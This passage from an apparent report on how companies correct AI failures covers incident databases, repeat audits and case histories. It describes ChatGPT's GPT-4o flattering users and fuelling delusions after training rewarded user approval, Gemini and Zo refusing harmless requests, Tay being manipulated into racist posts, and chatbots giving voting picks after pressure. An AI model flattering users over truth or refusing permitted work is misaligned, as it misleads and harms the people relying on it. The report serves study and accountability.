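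Pressure from someone with power seemed to matter more. In seven incidents with responses, a company had harmed users of a system it built and ran itself. In three of these, the authorities held the company to account, for instance under existing trading or data laws. In the other four, the company mostly did little more than make a statement or temporarily disable a feature. By contrast, when Microsoft harmed another organisation, it opened an inquiry within a month. These cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with the theory that companies respond to people who can harm their interests. Richards and colleagues also found no response from a large technology company in the typical cases where another business had deployed its language model.

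A failure can lead to new rules even if no company corrects anything. In 2023, pupils at a New Jersey high school circulated AI-generated nude images of girls in their year groups. The police recovered no images, which made it harder to trace who had created them. Parents organised meetings, one victim lobbied lawmakers in Washington, and the state committed to drafting a law against such images. This incident accounts for 21 of the 163 tagged reports.

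### Why some owners give up an algorithm

These counts do not explain why some organisations abandon a harmful system while others keep it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) looked for reasons in 40 algorithms that had drawn calls for their abandonment. Owners had abandoned 24 of them by the time of the study. The study built a timeline of each case from news articles, court documents and other public sources, then compared the systems that owners dropped within hours with those that lasted for months or years.

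That 60% is not a success rate for campaigns, because the researchers chose cases from a range of fields and needed enough public documents to reconstruct each one, which favours well-known disputes. They also counted a product as abandoned even if only one user had dropped it. For example, some American cities stopped using PredPol, which forecasts where crimes will happen, while dozens of others still had contracts. The company behind PredPol renamed itself Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police dropped the product.

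Johnson and colleagues identified seven factors that affected whether an owner abandoned an algorithm and how long that took. Most of them correspond to terms in the inequality that describes when a correction pays.

Owners gave up consumer products faster than systems that organisations used to make decisions about other people. Someone who uses a chatbot knows it exists, can post a screenshot of a bad answer and can stop using it. The South Korean start-up ScatterLab withdrew its chatbot Lee-Luda 20 days after launch, following complaints about hate speech. People assessed by a police or welfare office algorithm often don't know about it and cannot opt out. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before a public report revealed it. Consumer products therefore have a higher chance of exposure, q, and put more sales, R, at risk.

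Some algorithms did harm by doing exactly what their owners wanted. RealPage's YieldStar recommended rents to landlords, and the higher rents that tenants objected to were part of its appeal. Its supporters complained that human leasing agents had "too much empathy" to charge more. In such cases the harm is closely tied to the profit, G, and a more accurate algorithm might do more harm. Johnson and colleagues argued that a clearly stated aim gives campaigners something to oppose. They did not measure whether algorithms that were more valuable to their owners lasted longer.

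**Dependence** on an AI system raises the cost of correction, K. An owner can switch off a stand-alone chatbot without changing anything else, but a state that uses an algorithm to allocate home care must find another way to allocate it. When courts ruled such algorithms illegal, officials scrambled to set up a new process, for example by training human assessors. An owner can lower K by planning and budgeting for a replacement before anything goes wrong.

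**Visibility of criticism.** Two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about algorithms that screen reports of child mistreatment, Oregon's child-welfare agency decided to end its four-year pilot of one. The story also prompted a US senator to ask the agency about racial bias. Zoom users had noticed that its virtual backgrounds worked less well for people with darker skin, but the company did not respond until a post about the problem went viral. It then invited the post's author to a private call, so the public never learnt exactly what Zoom had promised. Companies were less likely to resolve the problem or withdraw the system when they answered critics in private.

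Early public notice allows critics to act before harm begins. Missouri published its plan for a home-care algorithm in advance, and legal aid organisations, outside researchers and nurses then filled out assessments to estimate how it would affect 1,200 patients.

Outside auditors can query a public chatbot, but not a tool that social workers use inside an agency. In Spain, an independent non-profit had to interview women by phone to study an algorithm that assessed their risk of domestic violence.

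Explicit bans worked faster than lawsuits under older laws. Lawyers in Idaho worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on expert advice to win a settlement over an algorithm that cut disabled people's care budgets. Courts also tend to hold the organization that deploys a system responsible, so a vendor can lose one customer and keep selling the same product to others.

Abandoning an algorithm seldom reversed the decisions it had already made. Johnson and colleagues knew of no employer that reconsidered applicants whom an abandoned tool had rejected, and no agency that reopened closed child-welfare cases. British exam boards were an exception. In 2020, they replaced algorithm-assigned grades with teachers' assessments a week after protests over the grades broke out.

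The seven factors fit the economic theory well, but the study does not test it. The researchers drew the factors from the same 40 cases that illustrate them and did not estimate how much each one mattered. Several factors also tend to occur together. A chatbot is usually a consumer product that anyone can test, that fails in ways that are easy to publicise, and that can be shut down with little effect on anything else. If a company withdraws one quickly, the case cannot show which of these features was decisive. Owners may also have had motives that public documents omit, such as poor financial forecasts or pressure from shareholders.

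### Newer studies measure disclosure

Of the 1,901 AI incidents in the sample used in *Whose Risks Count?*, companies reported only 33, or 1.7%, in their securities filings. Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither beforehand nor in its next filing. This share was 33% for system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, and 98% for harms to society, such as disinformation.

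Companies rarely changed their filings much after an incident. In 845 cases, the company had disclosed the type of risk both before and after the incident. Companies left the relevant passage unchanged in 45% of these cases and made only general edits in another 44%. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) followed 307 incidents at 21 listed companies through a year of filings. *Whose Risks Count?* reports that this study found a disclosure about the specific incident in 1.3% of cases.

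These figures are weak evidence of whether companies fixed the flaws. A company has to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one misleading answer from a search engine hardly affects Alphabet's value. A company could fix such a flaw the same day without ever mentioning it in a filing, or add a paragraph about the risk to a filing without changing the product.

None of these studies measures how often a failure recurs after a company responds to it, which would be the best evidence of whether responses are patches or repairs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still in its early stages. Kumar and colleagues left the performance of safeguards out of the statistics for their registry of AI agent incidents because too few sources reported it.

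Counting similar database entries would not reliably measure how often failures recur. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) examines the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) monitor, which automatically groups news articles into incidents. The monitor uses a four-day window, so an article that appears months later can create a second entry for the same event. A researcher who counted entries could mistake continued news coverage for a repeated failure and so overestimate how often fixes fail.

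### What news-based collections miss

News-based collections can make companies look either less or more willing to correct failures than they are.

If a developer changes a model without announcing it, the database entry looks the same as if the developer had done nothing, which makes the company look less responsive than it was. Updates to an entry may also stop too early. One prolific contributor to the AI Incident Database told Richards and colleagues that they stopped adding reports when new articles contained nothing new or when they ran out of time, so a fix made a year later could easily go unrecorded. Many lawsuits in the AIAAIC collection were likewise still unresolved when Xiao and colleagues studied it.

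The databases also include incidents that no identifiable company could have corrected. In the combined collection used in *Whose Risks Count?*, 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents involving misuse or malicious actors have no named developer or deployer. Such cases lower the measured share of incidents with a company response, even though there may have been no company to respond.

Incident databases leave out failures that nobody noticed, which makes correction look more common than it is. For example, if applicants never find out that an employer's screening software wrongly rejected them, the employer has little reason to fix the error, and no database records it.

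Gradual harms are missing for a similar reason. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents from the two main databases, both of which define an incident as a single event. A harm that builds up over years, such as the devaluation of human creative work, has no particular day on which a journalist can report it. Most of the incidents in the sample did hurt people other than the system's user, but the databases tend to capture this external harm only when it is sudden and obvious, as with a deepfake.

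Journalists prefer surprising or controversial failures, and incident databases draw mostly on reports in English. The companies in these reports are often large and under unusual public pressure to respond, so their behaviour probably makes the typical deployer look more responsive than it is. Unverified fixes add to this effect because a company gets credit for announcing a change whether or not it works.

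Nobody knows which of these errors is larger, and together they can put a database's correction rate far from the true one. Suppose that AI systems fail in 1,000 different ways in a year, newspapers report 100 of the failures, and companies announce design changes for 11 of those. A database built from the newspaper reports would show a correction rate of 11%. The true rate would be 46% if companies silently fixed half of the other 900 failures, and about 1% if they fixed none of them.

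Researchers cannot tell from the number of reported incidents whether a product is becoming safer. If reports about a chatbot double in a year while its use grows tenfold, it may be failing one-fifth as often per use, or people may be reporting a smaller share of its failures. To tell which, researchers have to run the same test on the product at two dates.

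## Repeat audits: did named companies improve?

In a repeat audit, outsiders run the same test on the same products on two or more dates. Unlike the compilers of an incident database, they know how many questions they asked, so they can calculate how often a product fails. They can also check whether an announced fix worked.

Repeat audits have to use the same test in each round. Suppose a translation app gets 12 of 100 medical phrases wrong in March and 4 of the same 100 wrong in September. It has improved on those phrases. If the testers had written new phrases for September, the new ones might have been easier. Even with identical phrases, the scores don't show whether the March result prompted the company to act, or whether the app also improved on phrases that nobody tested.

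### Face analysis in 2017 and 2018

One well-known repeat audit concerns software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. In May 2017, for a study called Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, a Chinese company that sells its software as Face++. Standard photo collections contained few women and few people with dark skin, so they assembled a new one from portraits of parliamentarians. Women made up 44.6% of the new collection and people with darker skin 46.4%. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

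*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reran the test on the same portraits in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not covered. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between a product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named by Gender Shades | Days to a new version | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
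| IBM | Yes | 66 | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 189 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 190 | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | – | Not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | – | Not measured | 22.5 |

Amazon and Kairos made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, so their gaps equal their error rates for darker-skinned women.

At the three named companies, error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The rates for lighter-skinned men fell by at most 0.3 points because the products already made few mistakes on them. Overall error also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies did not have to give up accuracy to treat the groups more equally. They had not been making money from the flaw, and fixing it gave them a better product to sell.

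IBM also published its own test, modelled on Gender Shades, and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. A customer relying on that figure would have thought the problem was nearly solved, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident, which left out many of the hard cases.

### Why the auditors named several rivals

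Buolamwini and Gebru borrowed their procedure from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw commonly tell the manufacturer privately, allow time for a fix and then publish. On 19 December 2017 they sent their paper to the three companies with the company names removed. The New York Times covered the study on 9 February 2018, and the researchers presented it at a conference on 24 February with the companies named. IBM had its new version ready by then, and Buolamwini presented IBM's updated results along with the original ones.

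Raji and Buolamwini argue that naming several competitors together puts each under pressure from the others, because once one of them fixes the flaw, the rest look worse if they don't. Results that don't name a company don't embarrass it, and an audit of a single company doesn't tell customers whether its rivals are any better. In terms of the inequality, publication made discovery certain and the ranking increased the sales at risk. Microsoft and Face++ released their updates one day apart, which fits this account but could be a coincidence.

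### Whether naming caused the improvement

The evidence that naming mattered comes mostly from the comparison with Amazon and Kairos. In August 2018, their products performed more like the named companies' products of a year earlier. If the whole industry had been improving at the same pace, they should have done about as well as the named companies' products did that month.

But this compares only five companies, and nobody assigned them at random to be named or not. Gender Shades picked its three partly for their market share. The follow-up added Amazon after news that police were using its software, and Kairos because it had taken a public interest in the study. Nobody had measured either of them in 2017. Amazon's gap might have been 50 points that year, in which case Amazon, without being named, improved about as much as Microsoft did. Kairos is also an awkward comparison because its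 chief executive wrote publicly about the audit, so the company evidently felt some of the pressure too.

More direct evidence is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. They may have been planning improvements anyway, but it is hard to believe the audit had no effect on their priorities.

The follow-up tested only portraits of politicians, so it is less clear whether the fixes also worked on other photographs. The auditors kept their portraits private between the two rounds, so the companies could not have trained on them. But the auditors had published enough detail for a company to assemble a similar collection, and it could have tuned its software to that kind of picture without improving it on others.

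Related software still had a similar problem in 2019, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, including ones that check whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The 2018 fixes had therefore not solved the industry's wider problem, but they may still have worked, because the institute tested a different task.

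IBM's attempt to remedy the problem by making its training data more varied also did some harm. The company built a face recognition dataset from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to be in one.

### Facebook adverts from 2016 to 2025

Auditors repeatedly named Facebook, but the flaw they reported lasted for years. In 2016 ProPublica reporters bought a housing advert on Facebook that excluded users by race. Facebook promised changes, but when the reporters tried again in 2017, the company still approved such adverts. A 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups restricted how advertisers could target adverts for housing, jobs and credit.

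The settlement dealt mainly with the audience that an advertiser asks for. Facebook's own software then decides which members of that audience see the advert, and this stage can discriminate even when the advertiser does not. Each time a user opens the app, adverts compete in an auction according to

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the software's prediction of how likely the user is to click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. If the software predicts that men are more likely than women to click on a job advert for lorry drivers, the advert will win more auctions for men's attention, even if the employer wanted to reach everyone.

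*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier audits of Facebook's ad delivery. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought pairs of adverts with the same neutral targeting and found that Facebook delivered them to audiences skewed by sex and race. Later audits found that the delivery of job and education adverts was skewed in ways that may have broken discrimination law. Another audit examined tools that find people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers, including a version that Facebook had adapted for housing, jobs and credit. The audiences were still skewed despite the 2019 settlement.

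In 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, reached a settlement with the US Department of Justice that covered delivery itself. Meta agreed to build a system that compares the people who see a housing advert with the people eligible to see it, and raises or lowers bids to bring the two closer together. The settlement measures the mismatch as

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

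If men and women are each half of the eligible audience, but men receive 40% of the views and women 60%, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. Meta must keep the variance by sex to 10% or less for 91.7% of adverts with at least 1,000 views, and the variance by race to 10% or less for 81% of them.

In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Meta announced that an independent reviewer had verified its compliance (Austin, 2023). Meta pays this reviewer and supplies the figures it checks. The reviewer recalculates the variance from those figures but does not buy test adverts, so it has few ways to tell if the figures are wrong.

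Imana and colleagues bought test adverts. Meta requires advertisers to label housing adverts, so the researchers could not run real housing adverts with the correction switched off. Instead, they advertised other things, such as a hair product, golf and university courses, and ran each advert with and without a housing label. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 unlabelled adverts and below 10% in all 18 labelled ones. The variance by sex was mostly small even without the label.

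This result is slightly weaker than it looks because the researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience. They estimated them by averaging the delivery of the corrected adverts, so those adverts were likely to come close to the estimate. The raw shares don't depend on it. The hair advert's audience was 60–65% Black without a label and 43–44% Black with a housing label, so the system was clearly changing who saw it.

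Meta's correction did much less for job and credit adverts, which the company had added voluntarily. When the same advert was labelled as either job or credit, its audience was 55–60% Black, closer to the uncorrected result than to the housing one. This part of the test used a single advert and three sets of users, so it cannot give a typical figure for job adverts. But the correction was much stronger for housing, where a legal settlement had set a public target. Meta had not committed to one for jobs or credit.

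The housing fix has gaps of its own:

- **Cost.** On average, the correction reduced the number of people an advert reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair advert, both groups saw it less. Imana and colleagues got better results by splitting an advertiser's budget between groups, so the extra cost was not inevitable.
- **Views instead of people.** Showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal.
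- **Size.** All adverts above the minimum count equally. In a sample of political adverts on Meta, the largest 19% received about 79% of the views. If housing adverts follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet its target for race while leaving most views uncorrected, though nobody has shown that it does.
- **Groups left out.** Upturn's *Evaluating Meta’s Variance Reduction System* (2025) points out that the system does not address disability, national origin or combinations such as race and sex together.

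These audits used different adverts and examined different tools, so they give a timeline but not a single score that can be tracked. Meta launched its delivery correction in early 2023, more than six years after the first ProPublica story, while IBM had taken 66 days. Publicity can't explain the difference, since Facebook had plenty. People can't complain about a job advert they don't know they missed, and advertisers don't get a breakdown of their audience by race. Predicted clicks are also central to how Meta sells advertising, so correcting the skew meant overriding part of the auction, whereas improving face analysis didn't require a comparable change to how the product was sold.

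### Chatbots on the news

Companies replace the models behind their chatbots every few months, so they have many chances to correct a failure. Three series of tests allow some comparison over time. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, checks whether chatbots repeat false claims. It published a one-year comparison in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) had journalists grade chatbots' answers about the news for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) checked answers to voters' questions against official websites.

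| Test | What it counts | Results by round | What changed between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Answers repeating a false claim | 18% (August 2024), 35% (August 2025), over 28% (January 2026) | The false claims; 10 chatbots became 11 in 2026 |
| BBC, then EBU | Answers with a significant problem | 51% (BBC, published February 2025), 45% (EBU, published October 2025) | One broadcaster became 22, in 18 countries |
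| States United | Answers with a factual error | Google AI 6.9% and ChatGPT 8.2% (autumn 2025), both 0% (early 2026) | Six states became three; more questions; Google's answer format |

By NewsGuard's figures, chatbots became nearly twice as likely to repeat a falsehood between 2024 and 2025, doing so on 35% of prompts, up from 18%. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to Cybersecurity Help's *AI chatbots now twice as likely to spread false claims*. The share that got an answer avoiding the false claim therefore rose too, from 51% to 65%. Among only the prompts that got an answer, the false share rose from 26% to 35%.

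Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the change to developers' decisions to make their chatbots decline less often and to give them access to the web, where they could pick up false stories. Both decisions made the products more useful for some questions. Users notice a refusal immediately but may never notice a false answer, so developers had a commercial reason to make both decisions even if the chatbots then misled more people.

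The rise is weak evidence about the effect of naming companies, because NewsGuard (2025) did not attach scores to named chatbots until that September. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a lower rate in the next round, the following January. We would expect a drop if naming worked, but the January round also used ten new false claims, which may have been easier to recognise.

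Scores for single companies are even less reliable. The Decoder reports 2025 rates of 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini, which would be three and five wrong answers out of 30. Perplexity went from a perfect score to repeating false claims almost half the time, too large a change to explain by a few unlucky questions. Mistral's rate was 37% in both years, according to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025).

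The fall from 51% to 45% in the broadcasters' test is not a measure of improvement, and the EBU and BBC warn against comparing the results from many publishers directly with the BBC's first study. They did find some improvement since that study, but EBU (2025) still reported major accuracy problems in 20% of answers. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing, although it was one of the two best performers in NewsGuard's 2025 round. A chatbot can be good at rejecting false stories but bad at citing sources for true ones, so a company that improves on one test may not have improved on the other.

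### Chatbots on elections

The drop to zero errors in the States United test looks like the clearest success, and some of it is probably real, but some may only reflect a change in the format of Google's answers. Around 2 February 2026, partway through the second round, Google began to answer many election questions with only a list of links, which makes no factual claims and so cannot contain a factual error. Google's summaries mentioned a state election website in 55.6% of answers before the change and in none afterwards, because there was no summary text left.

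ChatGPT kept writing full answers and scored zero errors, which is better evidence of improvement. But an answer could omit a lot without counting as wrong. When researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates 88.9% of the time.

A larger test that October found many more errors. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned researchers to ask seven AI services common voter questions, using the wording of popular Google searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9%, the mistake could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's about one in four and ChatGPT's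 about one in ten.

The October results don't show that ChatGPT had got worse since the winter, because the researchers asked different questions about different places. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a May 2026 test by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* recounts a 2024 test in which more than 40 election officials and other experts rated 130 answers from five models. Each test covers a single point in time, and putting the results in date order does not make them a repeat audit.

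McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, covered the October results for NPR the day before the election. NPR also ran its own test, in which reporters posed as invented voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five declined at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and pressed a little further, every chatbot except Gemini gave some of these voters a list of candidates.

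The companies' replies varied:

- **Anthropic**, which makes Claude, said that some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had partly used its interface for programmers. The nonprofit answered that it had compared this interface with the website and found similar results. Anthropic also said it had recently changed Claude's default instructions to handle requests for voting advice better.
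- **Microsoft** said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.
- **OpenAI** objected to NPR's own test, saying that it set out to provoke a particular response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT.
- **Meta** pointed to more than $30 billion of spending on safety and security over a decade.
- **SpaceX**, which runs Grok, did not reply.

Anthropic's objection about the interface is reasonable, because auditors should test the product that the public uses. But if the nonprofit's comparison was sound, the interface does not account for the errors. Anthropic had also been working on the problem before the NPR story. Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms* (2026) reported in mid-October that Claude would get state-by-state voting information from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organisation. The new data addressed a likely cause of the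 wrong deadlines, so it could correct them.

The timing mattered because an election has a fixed date. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US Claude conversations in a one-week sample concerned elections or voting. On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), so any error still uncorrected by then could mislead far more people. The company concluded that its safeguards had pointed users to reliable sources. An outside test could check that by asking the public version of Claude October's questions again, with the answer key updated for any rule changes.

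## Failures corrected within days or months

Two audit scores can show that a product improved, but not who pressed for the change or what the company left unfixed. Case histories provide some of that information. In five well-known cases between 2015 and 2025, companies stopped the visible problem within days or weeks after the failure became public or appeared in their financial accounts. They took months to remove its cause, if they removed it at all.

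### Google Photos, Tay, Zillow and Gemini

On 28 June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as gorillas. He posted a screenshot on Twitter, and a Google engineer replied within hours. The company soon stopped the app from using the label. This hid the mistake without making the software better at telling people from apes. When Wired magazine tested the app in January 2018, searches for "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" still found nothing. The New York Times still could not find gorillas with it in May 2023, and Apple's photo app seemed to have a similar block.

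Few users need to search their photos for gorillas, which helps explain why the patch lasted so long. A repair would also have to be almost perfect. If the app labelled ten billion pictures of people, an error rate of one in a billion would still produce ten insulting labels, any of which could become a news story.

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users soon got it to post racist messages, partly by telling it to repeat their words, and Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours. Two days after the launch, Microsoft apologised to the people Tay had offended and blamed the messages on a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness the company had overlooked. It did not relaunch Tay. That December it released its next English-language chatbot, Zo, which avoided subjects such as politics and religion. This made another scandal less likely, but Zo also shut down harmless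 conversations that touched on those subjects.

In 2018 the property website Zillow launched Zillow Offers, which bought homes using the company's price-prediction algorithm, then renovated and resold them. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Predictive Models Can Lose the Plot*, the algorithm failed to adjust when the housing market became more volatile in 2021. Zillow stopped making new offers in October and announced on 2 November that it would close the business. It lost an average of $25,000 on every home it sold in the last quarter of the year. The Wall Street Journal put the business's 2021 loss at $881 million.

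Zillow didn't need outside complaints to act, because each overestimate lost the company money when it resold the house. Sellers could refuse low offers, so overestimates were the most likely to lead to purchases. Zillow closed the business without solving the forecasting problem and laid off about a quarter of its staff, while homeowners who had sold at inflated prices benefited. It kept publishing the algorithm's estimates on its website, where errors cost the company far less.

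Google's chatbot Gemini, then named Bard, began to generate images on 1 February 2024. Within three weeks users were posting its pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google stopped the chatbot from generating images of people on 22 February and explained the failure the next day. To correct for known faults of earlier image generators, the company had tuned the system to show a range of people, but it had applied this too broadly and not allowed for prompts where a range made no sense. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

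Much of the harm fell on Google itself, which was ridiculed and kept the feature off for six months. It brought the feature back for paying users on 28 August, with a new image model. The long absence suggests that Google did more than filter a few prompts. To confirm that the problem was fixed, someone would have to test the feature on historical subjects that nobody had complained about.

### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

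Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, that made this tendency much stronger. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which is unusually detailed about the causes.

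OpenAI shapes its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

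An invented example shows how a new signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the new signal, user ratings, gives them 5 and 9. If the ratings make up a tenth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.7 to 6.3. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

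The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before release, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, a trial that gives two versions of a product to different users and compares how they behave. But some of the expert testers, who chat with each model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later described this as the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a programmer's commentary on OpenAI's post, thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust the automated and A/B tests over the experts.

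Users complained as soon as they received the update. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to block a release over bad behaviour even if the A/B test results looked good.

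### What employees told the New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. Their article agrees with OpenAI that the training had given too much weight to users' approval. On three other points, it differs from the company's account or adds something the company had left out.

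OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about the model's tone and style. But three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in the new version. Both accounts could be true if the team never put its concern into a formal test report. Even so, OpenAI's account omits that some of its staff had correctly identified the fault.

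In its post, the company reported only that users in the A/B test had liked the update, but four employees told the newspaper that these users were also more likely to come back every day. By then, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of success for the product team. The flaw could therefore be profitable, at least until people began to mock it.

Whether OpenAI had corrected the failure depends largely on whether the version it restored was also sycophantic. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, described that version as "more balanced". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Altman, the chief executive, conceded on X that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because the March one was better at mathematics, science and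 coding than its predecessor.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report that accompanied the next model, adds that the company adjusted the system prompt of the version it had restored, but says that such prompts change a model's behaviour less than further training does. The April response therefore removed only the most extreme flattery within days, and a milder form remained in ChatGPT's default model for about another 100 days.

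During those months, some people spent many hours a day with a chatbot that agreed with them. It told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Journalists collected these cases one by one, so we can't tell from them how common such crises were or how many would have happened without the chatbot.

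OpenAI had little chance of noticing the scale of the problem because its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress. The company had some warnings, however. In March Altman had received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. A month-long study of 981 people, which OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found the worst mental and social outcomes among the heaviest users. This may be because lonely or troubled people use ChatGPT more, but the result was still a reason to doubt that daily visits were a good measure of benefit.

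The two versions were very different problems under the inequality for when a correction pays. The April version embarrassed OpenAI in front of millions of users, while the March version did its worst harm in private, to a small share of users, and withdrawing it would have meant giving up technical improvements that others valued. This fits the commercial explanation, though without any test for sycophancy, a company that cared only about its users would also have been slower to act.

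### A safer model that some users disliked

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and made it the default. This time the company changed the training, scoring the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real ones and using the score as a reward signal. The new model was less validating and pushed back against delusions.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer, adding small touches such as "Good question". *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company as saying that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy as a result.

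In September OpenAI began testing a system that sends emotional or sensitive messages to a safer model, even if the user has chosen another one. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the switch applies to one message at a time and that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). The routing limited the harm GPT-4o could do without changing the model itself, but people who had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth could get replies from a different model when they most wanted GPT-4o.

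In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI told the newspaper that it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people return because ChatGPT is useful.

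The memo shows that a safety correction hurt OpenAI commercially and that managers noticed, but it does not show that staff weakened any safeguard to reach the goal. In the same month, OpenAI published the results of an update that made ChatGPT better at handling distress, so the company was pursuing both aims. Tests of the models it released afterwards are better evidence of which aim prevailed.

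OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models had taken on more of its warmth. That percentage understates how much people liked the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers who selected it themselves. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on people who were trying to recreate it. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* notes that outside programmers could still use the model through the company's API, the interface for building other products on it, so OpenAI continued to sell it to other deployers.

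### How much safer ChatGPT became

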